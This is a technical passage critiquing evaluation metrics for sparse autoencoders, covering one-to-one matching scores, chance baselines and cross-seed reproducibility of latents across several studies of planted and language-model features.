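However, uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat. A learner that starts from randomly chosen data points, like the one in the 2014 recovery experiment, has an advantage before training begins. Suppose a data point combines three orthogonal true directions with independent normal coefficients. Its direction is then uniformly random within the three-dimensional space they span, so its largest cosine with a true direction averages 0.83, regardless of how many dimensions the data have. The starting dictionary is a better baseline for such a learner.

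### When activations are correlated

In nonlinear ICA and related fields, the assignment score usually compares signals. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this use of the score, along with other measures of recovery, in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They found 62 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used the score. For their tests, they sampled true factors and computed the codes from them with a fixed formula instead of training encoders, so they knew the right answer and could attribute any misleading score to the measure. Unless they say otherwise, they used 5 factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged over 5 random seeds.

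They first gave the factors a common correlation $\rho$ and compared an encoder that returns each factor on its own, up to scale, with one that multiplies the factors by an invertible matrix, so that every code is a mixture. The score should distinguish the two encoders, and it does when the factors are independent. But as $\rho$ rises, the score of the mixed codes rises to as much as 0.97.

The algebra for two factors shows why. Let $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and let the codes be $Z_2 + \varepsilon Z_3$ and $\varepsilon Z_2 + Z_3$ with $0 < \varepsilon < 1$. Each code's correlation with its own factor is

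$$r(\rho) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $r$ is 0.89 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$, although the encoder is the same. The lowest value is $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2} = 0.87$, at $\rho = -\varepsilon$, and $r$ approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1 or $-1$. If both codes equal $Z_2 + Z_3$, the formula becomes $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, so two copies of the same mixture score 0.71 for independent factors and 0.97 at $\rho = 0.9$.

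Scores like these are less surprising given that, at $\rho = 0.9$, a code that copies the wrong factor perfectly still has a correlation of 0.9 with the right one, so only the last tenth of the scale is useful. The result for $\rho$ near $-1$ has little practical importance, since more than two factors cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. Joshi and colleagues note that with ten factors, the lowest possible common correlation is about $-0.11$.

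They also vary the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and find that the score depends on $\rho$ rather than on this number. They treat a condition number of 1 as no mixing, but a rotation by 45 degrees also has a condition number of 1 and mixes two factors equally. A measure of mixing therefore need not follow the condition number, so I would not count this second result against the score.

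### Missing factors and extra codes

In another test, Joshi and colleagues removed codes from an otherwise perfect encoder for ten factors. The assignment score stayed at 1 even when only one code was left, because it divides by the size of the smaller set. A regression that predicted all ten factors from the remaining codes explained a share of the variance close to the share of factors kept. When the only missing factor was the cube of another, the regression explained almost all the variance, because the codes still contained all the information. The assignment score doesn't fall in either case, so it can't distinguish a redundant omission from a harmful one.

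When an encoder has more codes than factors, the score depends on how the extra codes represent the factors. Adding rescaled duplicates left the score unchanged at every size. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several nonlinear codes, such as its sine and cosine, the score fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. The codes together still determined every factor, but no single code correlated strongly with any factor.

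The paper adds in a summary caption that the score is inflated for mixed codes when codes outnumber factors. The main text does not develop this claim, but a geometric calculation supports it. If five factors are independent with unit variance, the correlation between a linear mixture and a factor is the cosine of the angle between the mixture's coefficient vector and that factor's coordinate axis. The integral for random directions gives an average correlation of 0.68 between a given factor and the best of 5 random mixtures, and 0.90 for the best of 50. The correlation rises because there are more mixtures to choose from, although the mixtures are no purer.

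### Random encoders and the number of samples

The last test used codes drawn at random, with no connection to the factors. Any correlation between them is an accident of the sample. With $n$ samples, an accidental correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and each factor can choose among $m$ codes, so Joshi and colleagues estimate that the score is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}.$$

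Unlike the mixing problem, this one disappears with enough data. The number of factors has little effect as long as there are many more codes than factors, because nearly all the codes are then available to match each factor.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the score is unreliable whenever $m/n$ exceeds 0.1, but their formula doesn't support a rule based on this ratio. In the formula, $m$ enters only through its logarithm, so researchers should look at $n$ first. With 10 codes and 100 samples the formula gives 0.21, and with 4,096 codes and 40,960 samples it gives 0.02, although $m/n$ is 0.1 in both cases. For their example of a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples, say 400, the ratio is about 10 but the formula gives only 0.20.

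The scores they observed are much higher than the formula predicts:

| $m/n$ | Formula | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

A correlation can't exceed 1, and in small samples its tails are lighter than those of the normal approximation, not heavier, as part of their explanation assumes. The values in the formula column imply 10 codes and between 10 and 100 samples. For normal data, the sample correlation of two independent variables has exactly the distribution of a cosine between random directions in $n - 1$ dimensions. With 10 samples, the best of 10 codes therefore has an average correlation of 0.60. No one-to-one matching can average more than that, so the observed 0.95 does not fit these sizes.

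Using only a fifth of the samples would give roughly the reported scores. Joshi and colleagues hold out a fifth of the data for the measures that need a trained predictor, so their code may also have computed the assignment score on the held-out part, though this is a guess. Either way, their advice to report the score of a random encoder with the same $m$, $n$ and number of factors is sound, and it makes any rule of thumb unnecessary.

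### From samples to dimensions

Joshi and colleagues measure correlations between activations. The calculation for decoder columns is closely related, because a correlation over $n$ samples is the cosine between two vectors with $n$ entries after subtracting each vector's mean. Cai and colleagues also use this link, describing accidental correlations among variables with $p$ observations each by the angles between random directions in $p$ dimensions. For decoder columns, the dimension of the space takes the place of the number of samples.

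The result for random encoders therefore carries over, with a floor of roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m / p}$. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this formula gives 0.16, slightly above the more careful estimate of 0.15. Collecting more data lowers the floor for activations, but it doesn't change the score of a random dictionary, because the dimension of the activations is fixed.

The results for missing factors and exact duplicates also carry over, because they follow from the matching and the division, not from the kind of similarity in the table. The advantage of having more mixtures to choose from carries over too.

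Correlation between features doesn't directly affect decoder cosines, because they don't depend on the data. Two latents that both point halfway between two orthogonal feature directions score 0.71 against those directions however often the features fire together, while their activations may score 0.97 when the features are correlated. Correlation can still change which dictionary an SAE learns, for example by leading it to merge the features, but then the lower score reflects a real error in the dictionary.

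Overlap between the true directions does inflate decoder cosines. The formula for $r(\rho)$ also holds for unit vectors, with $\rho$ as the cosine between two true directions. A latent halfway between two directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each if they are orthogonal and 0.76 if they have a cosine of 0.15. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the latent's cosine with each is 0.97, so a dictionary with nearly parallel true directions calls for the same caution as strongly correlated factors.

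The low scores for a factor spread over several codes may not apply to SAEs either. In their tests with more than two codes per factor, Joshi and colleagues divide the factor's range into intervals and give each interval its own code. If an SAE splits a feature this way, the resulting latents can all share the feature's decoder direction, and the decoder score is then 1.

### Forced pairs

A full one-to-one matching pairs every direction in the smaller dictionary, even when no suitable partner is left. I call a pair *forced* if its two directions are matched only because better partners were matched to other directions or never existed. In the running example, the pair $e_2$–$w_3$, with a cosine of 0.28, is forced.

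One-to-one matching produces pairs even from pure noise. Aldous proves that in a large random table, the best matching pairs half of the rows with their best column, a quarter with their second best, an eighth with their third best, and so on. He also proves that any other matching with nearly the same total must agree with the best one on most rows. A stable, almost unique best matching is therefore not evidence that its pairs reflect a real correspondence.

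Forced pairs move the mean towards the chance level by an amount that depends on the setting. Suppose an SAE in 768 dimensions finds 54% of 16,384 directions exactly and its other latents are random. The leftover pairs have an average cosine of about 0.14, so the assignment score is $0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.14 \approx 0.60$. An SAE whose latents are all 53 degrees away from their true directions has the same score. The two SAEs need different remedies because only the first has learned any features well.

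In 8 dimensions the problem is the reverse. If a learner finds 4 of 16 directions exactly, the remaining 12 pairs average about 0.6 by chance, and the score is roughly 0.70. This is only 0.07 above the chance level, although the learner found a quarter of the dictionary exactly.

A paper should show the full distribution of matched cosines, as a histogram or a sorted curve, and not only the mean, because very different distributions can have the same mean. For example, the mean is about 0.6 both when 54% of features are recovered exactly and the rest have cosines near 0.14, and when every feature is off by 53 degrees. The histogram has two peaks in the first case and one in the second. Adding the matched cosines of a random dictionary to the same plot shows which part of the distribution chance can explain.

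The largest cosine that chance is likely to produce anywhere in the table depends on the number of directions and the dimension. Cai and colleagues show that for $n$ random directions in a high dimension $p$, the largest squared cosine is near $(4\log n - \log\log n)/p$. Adapting their result to absolute cosines between two dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions gives a largest value of about 0.21. A matched pair at 0.4 is then very unlikely to be due to chance, although the two directions are still 66 degrees apart. For two sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, the largest of the 256 cosines is typically about 0.86, so a pair at 0.8 could easily be due to chance, and we can't distinguish a moderately good match from a forced one from a histogram alone.

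Dropping the forced pairs and averaging the rest would be worse than keeping them, because a learner with one good latent would again score close to 1. If we set a cutoff, we should count the pairs below it as unmatched and either report their number or penalize them, as unbalanced transport does. We can use the chance distribution as a guide for setting the cutoff in 768 dimensions, but in 8 dimensions any cutoff high enough to exclude chance pairs also excludes directions that the learner has partly recovered.

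## One-to-one scores of sparse autoencoders on planted features

For 16 directions in 8 dimensions, chance alone gives an assignment score of about 0.63. Song and colleagues report the same score for one of the two SAEs in their main test on planted directions.

### TopK and standard SAEs in eight dimensions

They trained SAEs with 16 latents from five random initialisations on 50,000 samples, each with three active directions. The TopK SAE, with $k$ set to the correct value of 3, reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. The standard SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, reached 0.63. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1, the scores are about 0.92 and 0.

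The TopK result is clearly good. Its closest-match score must lie between 0.97 and 1, so requiring one-to-one matches lowers the score by at most 0.03. The mean could result from every latent being about 14 degrees from its matched direction, or from 15 directions being matched exactly and the last having a cosine of about 0.5 with its partner.

The standard SAE's score is harder to interpret. The SAE may have learned nothing, or it may have found a few true directions and repeated them, which would leave the other directions with worse matches than random latents would provide. Song and colleagues do not report a closest-match score from learned to true directions, which would separate the two cases because it would be close to 1 for repeated true directions and about 0.68 for random ones.

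Negative coefficients may also have handicapped the standard SAE, which would need two ReLU latents per direction but had only one. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps signs, so it needs only one. If the trained TopK SAE also kept signs, part of its lead comes from that rather than from how it enforces sparsity. But the paper's general description of TopK SAEs includes a ReLU before the selection. If the trained TopK SAE had that ReLU, both SAEs had the same handicap. Repeating the experiment with only positive coefficients would settle this.

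Song and colleagues also matched the five runs of each SAE with one another. PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and ended at a comparable value for both SAEs, so they propose it as a substitute when the true dictionary is unknown. Much of this agreement is automatic. Two random dictionaries match each other about as well as either matches the truth, so both scores start near 0.63, and those of the standard SAE also end there. At the other extreme, two runs with a GT-MCC of 0.97 must have a PW-MCC of at least 0.88, by the triangle inequality. A proper test of the substitute needs SAEs whose GT-MCC lies between these extremes.

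### Too many latents, or too few

Some of their other experiments provide such SAEs. These use TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ on data with eight active directions, but the number of latents differs from the number of directions:

| True directions | Latents | GT-MCC | Chance | PW-MCC | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The chance levels are hand estimates, made the same way as the one for 8 dimensions. They assume 20 dimensions, the number the paper lists for closely related experiments.

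With 80 latents for 800 directions, the SAE has a GT-MCC of 0.75. Random latents already score 0.67, because each can be matched to the nearest of 800 directions in a small space. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1, the SAE scores only 0.24.

With 160 latents for 80 directions, recovery is good but the runs agree less. Song and colleagues attribute this to "selection ambiguity", in which several latents match the same true direction about equally well and different runs end up with different ones. But duplicates alone would not lower PW-MCC, because two runs that had each learned every direction exactly twice would match perfectly. The runs must also duplicate different directions or contain latents that match no true direction.

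The second possibility fits the numbers well. If both runs found all 80 directions and their other 80 latents were random, the random ones would match each other at about 0.53, giving a PW-MCC of 0.77. But in a similar test, with 160 latents for 40 directions, Song and colleagues ranked the latents by their cosine with the true directions and found that it stayed high well past the fortieth, which suggests duplicates. The closest-match score is more informative here than GT-MCC, which leaves out surplus latents. A surplus latent would have a closest-match score near 1 if it were a duplicate and about 0.56 if it were random.

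### Common and rare features

In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 directions into 10 clusters of 80 and made the clusters' frequencies fall as a power of their rank. Each data point combined eight directions from one cluster. SAEs with 80 latents recovered the directions in frequent clusters better than those in rare ones.

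In this experiment the matching is useful in addition to its mean, because it assigns each latent to a cluster. The number of latents matched to a cluster with frequency $p$ was roughly proportional to $p^{\beta}$, with fitted values of $\beta$ between 1.26 and 1.46. For the mildest skew tested, this formula gives the most common cluster about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two, although the most common cluster occurs only ten times as often as the rarest. Some of these assignments are probably forced pairs, since almost any latent has a fairly close match among 800 directions in 20 dimensions. Song and colleagues find a weaker skew when they assign latents by their activations.

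They also define a cluster as "locally redundant" if it has more latents than directions, and suggest that frequent clusters may reach this state. A count based on one-to-one matching cannot detect this, because 80 directions can have at most 80 partners. Counting the latents whose closest direction lies in the cluster could detect it, but not in this experiment, where the SAE had only 80 latents in total.

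When all the clusters were equally frequent, the number of clusters affected the two scores differently:

| Clusters | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

The runs agreed more with each other as the clusters became smaller, but they came no closer to the true dictionary. PW-MCC would therefore be a misleading substitute for GT-MCC here, although the change is small and rests on three seeds per row.

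For a still larger model, with 400,000 directions in 50,000 clusters, Song and colleagues compared runs only with each other. Latents that fired more often agreed better between runs, and this relationship was much stronger with 10,000 latents than with 80. GT-MCC would have been of little use, because even a random latent in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.84 with the nearest of 400,000 directions.

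### The wrong number of active latents

The TopK SAEs in these tests used the correct $k$, which nobody knows for a language model. Song and colleagues therefore planted 40 directions in 8 dimensions, activated eight at a time, and trained SAEs with 40 latents and values of $k$ from 2 to 16. GT-MCC was highest at $k = 8$ and fell sharply for smaller values and more gently for larger ones. They reason that an SAE with too few active latents has to merge or ignore true directions, while one with too many can still find them all but may add near duplicates. They recommend a $k$ that is 20–50% too large over one that is too small.

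The result is ambiguous because the number of active directions, eight, is also the number of dimensions. Any eight linearly independent directions can reproduce every point in the space, so the peak may depend on the dimension as well as the true sparsity. The uniqueness theorem does not apply, since no dictionary in eight dimensions can meet its spark condition with eight active directions. Random latents would score about 0.71 in this setting, so part of the sharp fall may be a return to chance. Four active directions in 20 dimensions would have been a cleaner test.

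### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

O'Neill and colleagues ask whether a better encoder would help, using the same sizes as the first experiment (16 directions in 8 dimensions, with three active). They compare the SAE with three alternatives. The first replaces the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one extra hidden layer, and keeps the linear decoder. The second is sparse coding, which has no encoder and finds the codes for each data point by optimisation. The third takes the dictionary from a trained SAE and optimises only the codes.

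In two of their three experiments they supply either the true codes or the true dictionary.

1. With the true codes as training targets, only the encoder has to learn. The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE, and the MLPs reached about 0.6. In a larger version, with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the gap was slightly wider.
2. With the true dictionary fixed, the MLPs' codes scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Optimising the codes for each data point gave the best result, at about 0.75.
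3. With neither supplied, sparse coding gave the best codes, by more than 10%. The other three methods were close together. For the dictionary, both sparse coding and the MLPs beat the SAE by about 10%.

The second experiment is the most informative about the SAE's encoder, because its dictionary is perfect by construction and every error in the codes comes from the encoding. O'Neill and colleagues prove that some error is unavoidable for an SAE with more features than dimensions. Let $W$ be the $N \times N$ matrix that mixes $N$ features into $M$ dimensions and then applies the encoder's weights, without offsets. When only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, output $i$ must be 1, so $W_{ii} = 1$, and ReLU must remove the other outputs, so they cannot be positive. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, output $i$ is $W_{ii} + W_{ij}$, which must still be 1, so $W_{ij}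 = 0$. This holds for every pair, so $W$ must be the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the data pass through only $M$ dimensions, so the rank of $W$ is at most $M$, which is less than $N$.

The theorem rules out an SAE whose codes are perfect on every input. It gives no minimum size for the errors, and an SAE may still be accurate on most inputs. It also does not rule out a perfect decoder.

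Signs may account for another part of the shortfall. O'Neill and colleagues draw the coefficients from a normal distribution, so half of the active ones are negative. Suppose a ReLU latent reports every positive value of its feature exactly and is silent otherwise. With 3 of 16 features active, its correlation with the feature is

$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2 - q/(2\pi)}} \approx 0.73, \qquad q = \tfrac{3}{16}.$$

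An encoder of this kind would score only 0.73, even though no one-sided latent can do better without also firing on negative values. Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 are therefore less disappointing than they look.

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary SAE training, and its codes and dictionaries have different chance levels. With 1,024 test points, chance is around 0.07 for the codes. For the dictionary it is about 0.67, a little higher than in the first experiment by Song and colleagues, because the Pearson correlation removes one of the eight dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues report scores of 0.7 to 0.8 without separating codes from dictionary. Scores in that range would mean substantial recovery of the codes, but would be only slightly better than chance for a dictionary. When some features were more common than others, the range fell to 0.5–0.6. If this includes the dictionaries,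 they scored worse than random ones, which can happen when many latents point the same way.

There is some evidence that the SAE and the MLP learned duplicate columns. O'Neill and colleagues plot the inner products between decoder columns and find many values close to 1 for both models, which they take as a sign of superposition. But superposition needs only moderate overlaps, and a value close to 1 between unit-length columns would mean a duplicate. They trained these models without normalising the columns, however, so the values are not cosines, and they report that the effect weakened with normalisation. A closest-match score alongside the MCC would have shown more clearly whether the models learned duplicates.

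Lack of data may also have limited these dictionaries. The training set had 1,024 points, well below the 2,240 that Hillar and Sommer show to be sufficient at this size. But lack of data cannot be the whole explanation, because O'Neill and colleagues also ran a classical dictionary learner on data from the same generator, and it recovered both codes and directions better than their own implementations, including their sparse coding. The classical learner solves for the sparse codes with least-angle regression.

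### A benchmark with 16,384 features

All of these tests are small, and most have independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees where at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. On average, 34 features are active. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five seeds at each of several sparsity levels between 15 and 45 active latents.

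They compared five designs. Besides the standard L1 SAE, they tested JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold below which it outputs zero, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number per input can vary. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each input four times, with its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages it to represent common, general features in its first latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

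The Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC, although their reconstructions were poor. The Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions and a poor MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other on both measures. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would therefore have led to one of the worst dictionaries by MCC. Random latents would score about 0.15 on this benchmark. Planted features that have no latent do not lower the MCC.

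The benchmark also tests each latent as a classifier for its closest feature, which gave the same ranking at the top. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. The best Matryoshka SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true firings as labels, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

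Matryoshka SAEs did worse when few latents could be active, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to latents that almost never fired. Such latents have few chances to learn a direction, so they lower the mean. The main result, the low MCC of the Matching Pursuit SAEs, must come from latents that were in use, because these SAEs had no dead latents in any setting.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between the features. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs reconstructed their inputs less well. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed theirs better, but their MCC and F1 fell. The likely reason is that a flexible procedure can use accidental overlaps to fit an input with latents that do not correspond to its features. Relative to chance, MCC fell even further, because the chance level rose from about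 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions to about 0.25 in 256.

Dictionary width may explain why this result differs from that of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that a more powerful way of computing codes led to a better dictionary. Their dictionaries had one latent per feature, while the dictionaries here have one for every four features. When most features have no latent of their own, a flexible encoder can reduce reconstruction error more by fitting them with combinations of the wrong latents. The two studies also use different algorithms, so confirming this explanation would require testing both algorithms at both widths.

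Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also raised the standard deviation of a feature's strength across firings from 0.5 to 10, with average strengths of 4 to 5. As it rose, MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE. The standard L1 SAE had the best MCC at the highest settings, and they do not know why.

It is easier to explain why MCC and F1 move in opposite directions. Strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. The definition of a firing may add to the effect. The benchmark sets negative strengths to zero, which affects about a third of all firings at a standard deviation of 10, but the paper still counts a feature as firing whenever the generator has switched it on. If the code follows that definition, no SAE can detect the zeroed firings, and F1 falls however good the dictionary is. This definition does not affect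 MCC, which compares only directions.

Stronger correlations between features had a milder effect. They improved most reconstructions, slightly lowered F1, and had mixed effects on MCC. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead on MCC and F1 across these variations, except when firing was highly variable.

### Where the closest match is enough

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and used only the lenient score, from true to learned. In their simplest test, every direction was equally likely to be active, 20 were active on average, and the SAEs had the correct width and average sparsity. Three of the four designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, still recovered almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

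A one-to-one matching could not improve these results, because it cannot pair a direction with anything closer than its nearest latent. For the BatchTopK SAE, no matching can have more than three pairs above 0.8, so there is no need to solve an assignment problem.

The same argument does not work for success. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. If the cutoff for this figure was also 0.8, two true directions with a cosine of at least 0.28 could share a latent. In 100 dimensions, a typical direction has about seven neighbours that close among the other 3,199. A cutoff of about 0.87 would practically rule out sharing, because even the closest two planted directions are likely to have a cosine of only about 0.5. Such high recovery makes widespread sharing unlikely, but a one-to-one matching would have removed the doubt.

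Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. A correct match between $k$ and the data cannot be the reason, because the number of active directions varies between inputs and equals 20 for only about one input in eleven. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation, so it should have done better than TopK if the match were what mattered.

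When some directions were far more common than others, TopK again did best, recovering 43% of them, against 7–9% for the other three. All four found mainly the most common directions, though Matryoshka SAEs missed some of these and found somewhat more of the moderately common ones.

Matryoshka SAEs therefore lead in one study and fail almost completely in the other. The planted directions of Korznikov and colleagues overlap much more than those in SynthSAEBench. The average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36, compared with 0.15. Their SAEs also had to find every direction, including very rare ones, while the SAEs in SynthSAEBench could score well by finding only the most common quarter. Either difference could explain the reversal. The SynthSAEBench results do not include a TopK SAE, so they cannot confirm the advantage of TopK under correlation and hierarchy.

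### Both kinds of score on the same dictionaries

The four studies differ in what they report for their planted directions:

| Study | One-to-one matching | Closest match on the same dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GT-MCC and PW-MCC | Plots of each latent's similarity to the truth in one setting |
| O'Neill and colleagues | MCC of codes and dictionary | None |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | MCC | Feature uniqueness, and F1 for each latent's closest feature |
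| Korznikov and colleagues | None in the test above | Cosine of each true direction with its nearest latent |

Only Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define scores of both kinds for all their SAEs. Uniqueness is not an average of cosines, so the exact gap between the learned-to-true score and the MCC is unknown. The earlier limit on this gap, one minus the uniqueness, also holds when there are more features than latents.

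The missing one-to-one scores matter most in the middle of the range. In the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, sparse coding beat the SAE, which could be because it learned fewer duplicates or more accurate directions. TopK recovered 43% of the directions when some features were more common than others, but that figure is only an upper limit on the share of directions that have a latent to themselves.

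## One-to-one matching between separately trained sparse autoencoders

The true directions inside a language model are unknown, so researchers can't compute GT-MCC for an SAE trained on its activations. They can instead train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random seed and use its dictionary as the reference. If the activations determine a single dictionary and both runs find it, their columns must match one-to-one. A mismatch therefore means that at least one run failed, or that the activations allow more than one dictionary.

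A match is weaker evidence, because both runs may contain the same error. They can also match because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this possibility for an earlier study that matched latents between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. That study used SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, whose developers initialised every SAE with the same seed.

Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds can still reveal a failure that readable explanations do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated explanations accurately predicted when some latents fired, but few latents reappeared reliably across runs.

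### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed. Their double-matching test counts a latent as *shared* if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and as an *orphan* otherwise.

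By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

The cutoff of 0.7 is a judgement, but it suits the data because the matched cosines form a high group and a low group, and 0.7 is far above anything chance would produce. Two random dictionaries of 32,768 directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have an assignment score of about 0.15 and probably no pair above 0.23. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't. Even the pairs where they disagreed were therefore closer on average than random ones, perhaps because both dictionaries have more directions in the parts of the space where the activations vary most.

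The encoder condition can reject a correct decoder match. Suppose two runs both learn $a_1 = (1, 0)$, but one also learns $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the other $(0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder row for $a_1$ has to be orthogonal to the other direction, so it is $(1, -0.75)$ in the first run and $(1, 0.75)$ in the second. The decoder cosine for $a_1$ is 1, but the encoder cosine is 0.28, so $a_1$ counts as an orphan. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, and in the trained SAEs the encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. Still, when two runs disagree about one latent, its neighbours can become orphans too.

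### Many runs instead of two

Paulo and Belrose then added seven more seeds, for a total of nine SAEs. About 35% of an SAE's latents were orphans in every comparison with the other eight, down from 58% with a single comparison.

This decline would be much faster if every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in another run. Only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would then be orphans in all eight comparisons. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

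Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents reappear across separately trained SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that each layer reads and adds to. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder column whose cosine similarity with that latent's column was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

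Some orphans are interpretable, so a single run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful. In one example from Pythia, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model could predict its firing from that description with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner, at a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, and on average the latents found in more seeds had better explanations.

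The unstable latents in GPT-2 had little effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

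The individual directions did not reappear, but the subspaces that contained most of the unstable latents did. This fits the idea that different runs learn different bases for the same subspace, as they did for the directions planted in a plane. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, though, because the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 60% of the space's dimensions. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations might share a subspace that large merely because both follow the directions of high variance.

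### Width, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when they were wider or had more active latents per token, and a larger fraction when they were trained longer. The Llama SAEs were four times as wide as the Pythia SAEs, so the drop from 42% on Pythia to 30% on Llama can't be attributed to the larger language model alone.

The results from GPT-2 agree about the number of active latents and show what it costs to reduce it. All of these SAEs have 16,384 latents:

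| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most reproducible design had the worst reconstruction, but better reconstruction did not always come with lower reproducibility. JumpReLU explained more variance and had fewer unstable latents than TopK with 32 active latents.

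As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### The measured gap between the two kinds of match

A latent's closest match always has a cosine at least as high as its one-to-one match, so some of the disagreement between runs could come from requiring one-to-one matches. Paulo and Belrose checked this by finding each latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other SAE. For the vast majority of latents, this equalled the cosine from the one-to-one matching. The mean was only slightly higher with closest matches at every width, sparsity level and training length they tried, and using closest matches to label latents as shared left the shared fraction essentially unchanged.

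Gerasimov and colleagues made the same check starting from closest matches, which they used throughout because these take less computation. They repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm and compared the two sets of matched latents by their intersection over union (IoU), the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The IoU was 0.978.

If each set contains the latents with a match at 0.7 or above, the one-to-one set lies inside the closest-match set, because a latent whose assigned partner passes the cutoff also has a closest match that passes it. An IoU of 0.978 then means that 2.2% of the latents in the closest-match set drop out when no two latents may share a partner. With 75% of 16,384 latents matched in an average comparison, that is about 270 latents.

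Most orphans on Pythia have no close counterpart, so the Hungarian algorithm doesn't explain the 42% figure. The closest-match score would reveal a close counterpart even if the algorithm had assigned it to another latent, and for most orphans it reveals none.

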